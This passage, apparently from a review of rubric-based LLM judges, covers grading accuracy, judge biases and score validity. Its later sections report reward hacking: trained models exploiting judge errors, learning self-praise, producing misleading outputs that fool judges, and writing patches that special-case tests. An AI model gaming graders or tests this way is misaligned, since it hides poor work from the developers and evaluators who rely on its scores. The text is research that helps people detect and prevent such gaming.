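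The experts should grade before they see the judge's verdict. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), nine students assessed a judge's grading of engineering problems while able to see its scores, and the reported correlation was 0.975. Nagl notes that human graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen, so this figure probably overstates how well independent grades would match the judge's.

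Experts also need the right evidence. In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two doctoral students and several models looked at pictures of computer-generated parts and decided whether each matched a reference design. The students and models agreed strongly with each other, but only moderately with exact measurements of the shapes. Both accepted some parts with wrong dimensions that didn't show in the pictures, so human labels made from those pictures would have confirmed the models' mistakes.

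An evaluator can correct a judge's pass rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity if experts grade a random sample of the solutions. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 2,000 solutions, and experts grade 200 of them chosen at random. In the sample, the judge passes 61% and the experts pass 57%. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for all 2,000 is 56%.

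In this method, the judge grades many solutions and the experts' grades are used to correct for its errors. If the judge makes errors at the rates in the earlier example, the margin of error is about 4 points. With the experts' 200 grades alone, the margin would be about 7 points, and reducing it to 4 would take more than 500 expert grades. How many expert grades the method saves depends on how accurate the judge is. If the judge's verdicts were nearly random, the correction would add more noise than it removed, and the evaluator would do better to use only the experts' grades.

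### Sending uncertain cases to an expert

Statistical correction fixes an average, but a company that has to accept or reject particular solutions needs each verdict to be right. One option is to let the judge decide the clear cases and defer the rest to an expert, but it is difficult to tell which cases are unclear.

Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that one of them may have made a mistake. Peng and colleagues found that the leading judges made mostly different mistakes. The errors made by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records, while the other two were more often too lenient.

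Suppose two judges each get 10% of yes/no criteria wrong, and both are wrong on a fifth of the criteria that at least one gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 3.3% of all criteria, and they disagree on the 13.3% where only one is wrong. If an expert correctly settles every disagreement, the error rate falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the expert reads fewer than one criterion in seven.

Running one judge several times is a weaker test because it exposes verdicts that change from run to run, but not the consistent mistakes that GPT-OSS-120B made on many coding criteria. Other signs that the examiner should review a solution are a verdict of "cannot assess" and a total score close to the pass mark. Nagl says the examiner should also review solutions whose approach the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

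When a rubric has many required criteria, solutions that fail only one are worth rechecking. In the example with 17 criteria, 42% of perfect solutions pass, and another 37% fail because of a single wrong verdict. If an expert rechecks the failed criterion whenever there is only one, 79% of perfect solutions pass. The expert checks one criterion for each of these solutions instead of 17. Rechecking only failures can't catch solutions that passed by mistake, so it suits rubrics where wrong failures are the main problem.

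If every judge confidently makes the same error, no sign of uncertainty will reveal it. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three examiners interpreted an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. Agreement among the judges would have hidden a real dispute. Experts therefore need to grade a random sample of the cases that the judges consider clear. Nagl also points out that it isn't known how reliably examiners would correct a judge's confident but wrong proposal.

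### Testing whether a judge is equivalent to an expert

Before replacing an expert with a judge, an evaluator can use an equivalence test to check whether the two are interchangeable. The evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable difference between them, and the judge passes only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. A test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy sample can hide a large one.

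*AI Judges in Design*, by Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, combines such a test with eight other checks. The study used two sets of early design sketches that experts had already rated from 1 to 6: 934 of milk frothers and 143 of smartphone holders. The judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and most received nine rated examples before grading.

The checks compare the judge with one expert at a time:

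- Two measure agreement, with a weighted kappa and an ICC.
- Three measure the size of the errors: the average error, any constant bias, and the spread of the differences.
- One compares the order of the sketches, and another compares which sketches come out on top.
- A difference test looks for a significant gap between the two sets of ratings.
- The equivalence test requires the average difference to be less than 1 point.

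For the first seven, the standard is how well two experts agree, with a 20% allowance. On creativity, two experts differed by 1.26 points on average, so the judge may differ from an expert by up to 1.51 on average. The 1-point margin in the equivalence test is also based on the difference between experts, which averaged 1.08 points.

The o3 judge passed an average of 7 of the 9 checks on creativity against one expert but only 4 against the other. On drawing quality, the averages were 8.7 and 4.3. Edwards and colleagues found that the judge sometimes agreed with an expert more closely than the two experts agreed with each other. For creativity, the experts' agreement was a low standard, with a kappa of 0.24. A judge that matches it is about as inconsistent as a second expert, which may not be good enough for choosing a design.

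The judges did worst on the qualities where the experts agreed most. On usefulness, the o3 judge passed 3.7 checks against one expert and 1.7 against the other, and the trained novices who also rated the sketches did no better. On how well the smartphone holders suited 3D printing, a third expert passed all nine checks against both of the others, while the o3 judge passed 5 and 7.3. Usefulness and suitability for 3D printing are the closest of the rated qualities to what a technical rubric measures. The models are now old, and nobody has shown how a current judge would do on the same test.

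Using several checks was worthwhile because a single check can mislead. One novice passed the equivalence test against an expert on creativity, although their ratings agreed no better than chance (kappa of −0.01). The novice rated some sketches too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. The difference test, in contrast, can be too strict. With about 875 sketches, it detects even small gaps, and the two experts failed it on creativity when compared with each other.

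An evaluator who adapts the method to code or chemistry would need to choose margins that suit the decision being made. A judge that ranks candidate designs for an engineer to review does no harm by scoring them all a point too high. If the judge decides which code changes to merge, it needs a margin specifically for wrong approvals, and two experts who often approve bad changes would be a poor standard for setting that margin.

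## Whether the score measures the quality of the solution

A judge can agree with experts, give the same verdict every time and still produce a score that supports the wrong conclusion. Nagl borrows a method for checking this from research on exams. A score is valid for a particular use if evidence supports every inference from the answer to the decision based on the score, so a score that is valid for one decision may not be valid for another.

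### From an answer to a decision

Suppose a coding agent scores 80% on a refactoring benchmark, and a company considers letting it merge changes without review. The company would rely on four inferences.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From answer to verdict | A change gets a "met" because it meets the criterion. | The judge gives credit for tidy comments. |
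| From verdicts to score | The criteria and weights cover what makes a refactoring good. | Nobody wrote a criterion about readability. |
| From score to ability | The agent would do as well on similar work. | The instructions named the interface, so the agent made few design decisions. |
| From ability to decision | That ability is enough for the job. | One bad change in five would be far too many for this company. |

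If any one of these fails, the conclusion is unsupported, however strong the evidence for the other three. The step from score to ability is easy to overlook when a test mixes several kinds of task. Nagl cites an estimate that put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile on the US bar exam overall, but only the 42nd on the essays.

Running a judge again is only a partial test of whether its scores measure quality. *Reliability without Validity* showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away. Yet both judges had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, meaning that they almost always repeated their verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would contain no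 information about quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 0.2 points away from half, so this bias is avoidable.

### Length, order and formatting

Length is the best-known feature that can affect a verdict without affecting quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of its article's length. The average gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%.

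Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can hold more facts, and no people graded these summaries. A fairer test is whether the judge rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this test on simulated scores by subtracting the human score from the judge's score and checking whether the difference grows with length. The test reveals a length bias that had been built into the data and that the tutorial's earlier checks on reliability and agreement had missed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, has similar evidence from real comparisons. When people called two answers equal and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

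The bias doesn't always favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which return only a score and are usually used to train other models, on school mathematics problems. Four of the five scored the correct solution above a wrong one less often when the correct solution was long-winded than when it was concise. For one of them, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. For the fifth and oldest model, it rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15, and it was positive for some models and negative for others on the same type of task.

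These studies used different judges, so the task doesn't explain all of the variation. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred versions with added filler, while a Claude model judging the same answers slightly preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them usually, and correctly, preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short. Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, length and verdict had a correlation of less than 0.011. An evaluator can't assume a bias of any particular size or direction, but can easily test for one by padding some solutions with repetition and checking whether their scores change.

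Order matters mainly when a judge compares two answers. After making the summaries in each pair equally long, Zarei and colleagues swapped their order and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. This happened in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, whereas choosing at random would give 50%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article, and moving the article usually moved the preference with it.

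The summaries were so similar that many pairs may have had no clear winner. Letting the judges declare a tie and making them assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreements between their verdicts in the two orders by 44 to 65%. A developer who asks a model to compare two good refactorings should also allow ties, since a forced choice may depend on which one the model saw first.

The influence of formatting is harder to detect by comparing a judge's scores with people's, because it affects both. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both human graders and language models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites work showing that code judges also respond to surface features that should have no bearing on correctness.

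### When the judge grades its own family

A judge may also be too generous to its own work or to the work of related models. To measure this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, needed criteria with known answers. They took the hidden tests for 177 programming problems and turned each test into a yes/no criterion. They then looked only at tests that the code had failed, and calculated:

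self-preference ratio = judge's wrong passes on its own code (%) ÷ its wrong passes on unrelated models' code (%)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its high ratio came from a small number of errors.

To test whether a strong model's few failures are simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how difficult all 12 judges found them to grade. GPT-5's ratio was 0 in the easiest group but between 7 and 15 in the other three. One plausible reason is that a model that misreads a problem while writing code will often misread it the same way while grading. Clearer criteria wouldn't fix that, since a test result is already about as objective as a criterion can be.

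Self-preference can change a published score. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers between 4 and 5 points more out of 100 than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the difference was almost 11 points, while the Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. The bias affected criteria that describe faults more than those that describe merits. On another benchmark, majority votes by judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

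In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. With a rubric, judges still ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, only slightly less than the 1.26 places without one.

Zarei and colleagues, however, found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B, which both wrote and judged summaries. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) studied marking at Durham University and found that LLM judges gave AI-written essays lower marks than student essays, although human markers gave both almost the same average (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*). The judges weren't grading their own essays, so this doesn't rule out self-preference, but it suggests that judges don't automatically give AI-written text higher marks.

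### Solutions and qualities that the rubric leaves out

A score can also mislead because of what it omits. Nagl's October 2026 review lists eight requirements for grading legal answers. A grade should reflect the skill being tested, be reliable, come with reasons, give credit for defensible alternatives and be hard to manipulate. The method should also be affordable at scale, help the writer improve and leave the examiner in control.

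Some of these requirements come from the rights of exam candidates, which an AI system doesn't have. But a developer still needs to see the reasons for a score to find mistakes in the grading, and someone still has to be responsible for the standard. German exam law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong just because it differs from the expected one. This rule matters even more for open-ended technical tasks.

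Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on alternative solutions. This gap is easier to close in technical fields, because evaluators can often prove that an unusual solution works. Engineers could write five very different refactorings that pass the same tests, have experts confirm that they are equally good, and check whether the grader scores them equally.

There is already reason to doubt that the score measures the quality of the solution. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs that simulations had confirmed to be correct or faulty. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The correct designs weren't necessarily unusual, and an overly strict judge would find even more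 to object to in an unfamiliar approach.

An alternative solution can also make part of a rubric irrelevant. Suppose a chemist writes a rubric for a synthesis involving a sensitive group of atoms. The rubric gives 4 points for choosing a suitable key reaction and 6 for protecting the sensitive group and freeing it afterwards. Another route uses a milder reaction, so the group needs no protection, and the route can earn only 4 of the 10 points. If the program skips the irrelevant criteria, the route can score 4 out of 4, but that perfect score is based on much less evidence.

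Nagl describes the same problem in law and leaves the choice of total to the examiner. In chemistry, the choice depends on what the score is for. The milder route saves two steps and may deserve full marks as a route, but it doesn't show whether the planner can handle protection. If only the quality of the route matters, the chemist can avoid the problem with a single 10-point criterion requiring that the sensitive group survive the synthesis.

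Experts may also leave a quality out of the criteria because it seems too obvious to write down. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for members of a public procurement appeals board. A language model given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The exam committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The sample is small, and nobody tested whether an explicit rule about such errors would have helped. To find omissions like this, evaluators could show experts the highest-scoring solutions and ask which ones they would still reject.

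### One mistake and several lost points

In technical tasks, later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent designing a shelf bracket might have to estimate the load, then use it to calculate the thickness, weight and cost, with each of the four numbers worth 25 points. Suppose the agent underestimates the load by half but does every later calculation correctly. A judge that compares each number with the reference gives it 0 points, because all four are wrong. A judge that checks the later steps against the agent's own load estimate gives it 75.

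The later numbers are follow-on errors, wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Under German exam law, examiners may not penalise the same mistake again for such errors, although they may decide how heavily the original mistake counts. 75 is the better score for judging how well the agent calculates, but it is dangerously high for deciding whether to install the bracket, because the bracket may break. A rubric can serve both purposes if it grades each calculation using the agent's own earlier numbers and separately requires that the finished bracket can hold the real load.

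Nagl found no legal grader that anyone had tested on follow-on errors either. BenGER's judge is instructed not to penalise a mistake twice, but that doesn't show that it complies. Nagl proposes changing an early decision in a real answer and adjusting the later steps to match. The score should then fall only as far as the examiner's rule allows. The examiner should also add a new mistake to a later step, because a judge that ignores every error after the first would otherwise pass the test. For the bracket, a short program could produce hundreds of such variants.

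### Real students' mathematics

Follow-on errors were a large part of the problem in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on high-school mathematics. It uses 224 student answers from real exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as sequences and trigonometry. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with points for each step. For comparison, AI models wrote another 224 answers to the same problems, and experts graded them in the same way.

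| Judge | Exact score on student answers | Off by 2 points or more on student answers | Off by 2 points or more on AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker regraded 50 of the student answers with the same rubric. The two markers gave the same score 82% of the time and were never 2 points apart. Language models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to grade answers to it well.

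Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least 2 points off. In 26 of them, Gemini and the expert disagreed mainly over how severely to treat a mistake. One student made an algebra error while simplifying a function and then worked with the wrong function. Gemini identified the error but credited the later steps and gave 11 out of 14, while the expert gave 2. In another case, a student found the right area for a triangle but skipped several steps that the rubric required. Gemini treated the skipped steps as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9.

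A teacher who forgives follow-on errors might agree with Gemini in the first case. The disagreement is partly about marking policy, but two people with the same rubric applied the same policy, and the judge didn't. Changing the prompt didn't fix this. Mao and colleagues tried three other grading procedures, and Gemini's share of exact scores stayed between 35% and 39%. The two best judges also stayed below 40% when given two graded answers to the same problem.

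All four judges graded AI-written answers more accurately than student answers. Mao and colleagues suggest that AI mistakes are more alike and easier for a model to predict. Untidy presentation doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers had 72 badly graded student answers rewritten in a standard format, the judge was still at least 2 points off on 89% of them.

This matters for benchmarks that compare AI systems with people, because a judge tested only on AI-written solutions may misgrade the human ones and so distort the comparison. When all the solutions come from AI, the last column of the table is more relevant, although those answers came mostly from small models imitating students. A leading model's mistakes may be harder to find.

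### Physics questions, plots and essays

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much the type of task affects a judge's marking, using five models as judges: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between the average of the five judges' marks and the marks of human markers. The exception is the plots, where only three of the models could read images and the table gives the range of their separate correlations.

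| Work | Amount | Help for the judge | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 answers | None | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | None | 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | Official solution | 0.89 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 plots | Scoring guide and the student's notebook | 0.84–0.91 |
| Short essays | 55 sets of five | None | 0.09 |
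| Short essays | 55 sets of five | Guidance and graded examples | 0.03 |

The model judges did well when the work had visible features to check, such as a number, a derivation or labelled axes. On essays, they did no better than chance, but the human markers hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.05 between pairs of markers. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't judge essays, because there was no stable human ranking to match.

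The graded examples made the judges look more accurate than they were. Without guidance or examples, the judges' average essay mark was 13.4 points out of 100 away from the human average. With both, the difference was 3.2 points, less than the 6.8 points between two human markers. The judges had learned roughly what marks people give, but not which essays deserve them. Someone who gave every set of essays 66, the human average, would also look accurate. An evaluator who reported only the average error would conclude that the examples had made the judges better than a person.

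Disagreement among the judges also predicted marking error only on some tasks. On the school and textbook questions, sending the 20% of answers with the most disagreement to a person would have caught 59% of the total marking error. On the essays, choosing answers at random would have caught more of the error than this method. Some technical criteria resemble the essays. If different chemists' rankings of synthesis routes by strategy are unrelated, a judge's small average error on strategy means little, so evaluators should first check that experts can rank the work consistently.

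### Grading work that the judge could not do

Evaluators increasingly want to grade work at the limit of what any model can do. Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. There is no similarly easy way to check whether a synthesis plan is the best available, because the judge needs to know the alternatives and what tends to go wrong. Nagl cites research in which judges without a reference solution agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

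The physics study partly supports the usual reply that a good rubric or reference solution supplies the missing knowledge. Without the official solutions, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. These answers had sensible units and plausible numbers, such as 2.76 kg of water where the correct figure was 2.59 kg. With the official solutions, the number fell to 2. Across all the school and textbook questions, the average error of the judges' combined mark fell from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%.

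Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges false solutions. A model had altered each official answer, for example by flipping a sign or making a number ten times too large. The judges' average error rose to 31.6%, far higher than with no solution. In five cases, every judge gave zero to a correct answer with several steps of sound working. The researchers had told the judges to compare each answer strictly with the solution, so the judges were partly just following instructions. But judges that grade open-ended work often have similar instructions. FrontierScience's judge, for example, must treat the rubric as correct even when it seems wrong.

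Giving a judge a correct solution to grade against can make it too rigid. All five judges gave zero to 12 correct answers when they had the official solutions, up from 9 when they didn't. They had trouble with rough estimates, rounding and unfamiliar wording. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre field is than a 100-yard field. The answer 9.361 yards got no credit, although it rounds to the official answer of 9.4 yards.

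A reference solution therefore lets a judge grade some work it couldn't do itself, but only if the expert who wrote the reference was right and anticipated the answer being graded. It helps least when that answer is better than the expert's. In the audit of synthesis routes, for example, Claude Opus 5 passed nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's plans, but some may contain mistakes too subtle for the judge to recognise.

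Evaluators can measure how much a judge relies on the text they give it. They could put deliberate mistakes into a sample of rubrics, ask the judge to report anything that looks wrong, and count how many of the mistakes it finds. If it finds few, experts need to check the rubrics more carefully, because the judge can't be relied on to catch errors in them. Evaluators could also have the judge solve the task before it sees the reference, and send an expert every case where the two answers conflict. On tasks that the judge can't solve, most of those conflicts will be the judge's own mistakes, so experts will have more work on the tasks where the judge was supposed to reduce it.

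## What happens when systems are optimised to please the judge

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. A model trained this way can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### From a rubric score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. On a mathematics problem, the grader can be a program that checks the final answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a rubric and a judge instead. Their model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets.

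The training software then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about common pitfalls 0.9. An answer that calculates correctly but recommends the full dose could miss three of the seven criteria and still earn 2.7 of 5.3 points, or 51%. If the 16 answers to this question average 40%, training makes this dangerous answer more likely.

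### How a rare error grows

Suppose a criterion requires a synthesis plan to explain how a certain reaction could fail. When the model tries to explain this properly, it succeeds half the time, and the judge grades these attempts correctly. In 2% of its plans, the model only says that the reaction needs care. This never meets the criterion, but the judge accepts it 80% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training changes the share of each kind of plan in proportion to its average reward. Real training is more complicated but has a similar effect.

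| Rounds of training | Plans with the vague remark | Judge's pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 18% | 55% | 41% |
| 10 | 69% | 71% | 15% |
| 15 | 96% | 79% | 2% |

Before training, the judge is wrong about only 1.6% of plans, an error that an evaluator could reasonably ignore. After 15 rounds of training, it is wrong about 77% of them, although the judge hasn't changed. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure.

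In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) set out to induce reward hacking by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen surface feature, such as praising itself. They also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without it stalled or fell. One model started at 42.8 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Ordinary training raised its score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

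When a judge has several flaws, the one a model exploits first can depend on how often the model already shows the behaviour, as well as how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied these two rates for each flaw. In all 12 main training runs where the model exploited the judge, it started with the flaw that had the highest product. Ranking the flaws by the judge's error rate alone picked out the right one in only six of those runs. The researchers had taught the small model these behaviours beforehand, because they were otherwise too rare for training to pick up.

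Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where an answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. In a group of eight, a rewarded answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded, but only about 0.5 if six are. Difficult technical tasks may therefore be especially vulnerable, because a model's proper attempts at them usually fail.

### Where rubric rewards have helped

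Despite these risks, rubrics can be a better training signal than a judge's overall impression. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using rubrics that other models wrote from reference answers. Compared with training on a judge's single score from 1 to 10, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

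In a smaller experiment, they used HealthBench questions for training and kept 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

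Most of the improvement over a simple score came from giving the judge a reference answer, so the rubric itself contributed less. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because a multiple-choice question has a fixed correct answer.

Some evidence also comes from technical work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen group built a web-page judge that clicks buttons and fills in forms before scoring a page against a rubric. The group had a model make four attempts at each page and trained it on the attempts the judge preferred. The model's score in the group's human evaluation, which is a more direct sign of better work than the judge's score, rose from 78 to 84.

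### Wrong credit and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress was real. They trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers but didn't affect the training.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority verdict. During training, it began giving the trained model credit on criteria the model had previously failed. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early on and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

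As in the tests by Peng and colleagues, the judges often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. They also gave credit for points that the answer never stated. The mix of errors barely changed during training and was similar for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge.

A more accurate judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

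The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalising faults. A model could earn more points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings than by removing mistakes. No humans compared the final answers, so the panel's preferences are weaker evidence than an expert review would be. But the same models reversed their preference without the rubric, and the judge's grading errors alone can't easily explain that.

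### Judges that reason before scoring

A reasoning model might be harder to exploit as a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some after reasoning and others immediately. They then used each smaller judge to train other models to follow general instructions, and had the reference judge score those models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

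Before training began, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, but they had very different effects in training. Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. Neither adding rubrics nor penalising models for moving too far from the original model prevented it.

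With reasoning judges, scores from the reference judge rose too. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to produce misleading outputs that scored well without doing what the user had asked. Changing the reference judge's instructions to target these outputs didn't solve the problem.

One of these models, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 89.6% for creative writing on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, while Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, scored 85.2%. The misleading outputs had therefore worked on a judge from outside the experiment. The other two models trained in the study didn't do as well on that benchmark, and current judges may be harder to mislead. Still, a high score from a stronger, independent judge doesn't prove that training worked.

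### Rubrics for choosing a code patch

Developers can also use a rubric without training on it by generating several solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. Two models each wrote 16 patches per problem. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote a rubric, and GPT-5 used it to grade the patches without running them. The benchmark's hidden tests then determined whether the chosen patch was correct.

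| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Claude | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics achieved 56 to 63% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the model-written tests achieved 36 to 38%. Rubrics were also cheaper, at about $0.29 per problem compared with $0.52. These results show that Claude was better at writing useful criteria than useful tests. Rubrics may not be better than good tests, since the hidden tests were the standard for every method.

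The rubrics also gave low scores to some patches that passed the hidden tests. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria that these patches had failed and rated 54% of the objections useful, often because the patch missed the root of the problem or an unusual case. The other 46% were mostly redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. Rejecting every low-scoring patch would therefore discard some good ones.

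Choosing among 16 patches by score exploits the judge's errors less than training does. An overrated patch can still get the highest score, but the model that wrote it isn't trained on that score. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't use their rubrics as a training reward, and they name reward hacking as one of the difficulties of doing so.

### Gaming tests and gaming judges

A program can't pass tests through persuasive writing, but it can pass by treating the tested inputs as special cases. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a patch in public training data that skipped the exact item the test checked instead of fixing the general problem. Rajan ran 873 patches from that collection that had passed their tests but differed from the original fix. On an input described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the original. A model reviewed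 these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes, while most of the other differences were harmless.

Rajan also asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A test suite that seems adequate against one model can be too weak against the next. The models could see the tests and part of the correct fix, so these rates don't show how often an agent would cheat in normal use.

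A long program can look thorough to a judge that only reads the code, even if its buttons don't work. When the Qwen group trained models with judges that looked at a web page's code, the models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. Training with the judge that used the page kept the code's length stable and led to better test scores.

Special-casing is usually easier to confirm than a judge's mistake about a written argument, because running the patch on other inputs can settle the question.

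### Combining tests with rubrics

SWE Atlas requires solutions to satisfy both tests and expert criteria, and the same combination could serve as a training reward. If a shortcut had a 20% chance of passing the tests and an independent 20% chance of satisfying the judge, it would pass both only 4% of the time. But training could still find shortcuts that pass both, so the combined check may become less effective over time.

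There is some evidence that combining automatic checks with rubrics helps. Raghavendra and colleagues chose better patches when they used model-written tests and rubrics together than when they used either alone. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe training that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than training with either reward alone. Neither result shows what happens when a model trains for a long time against both tests and a rubric for the same solution.

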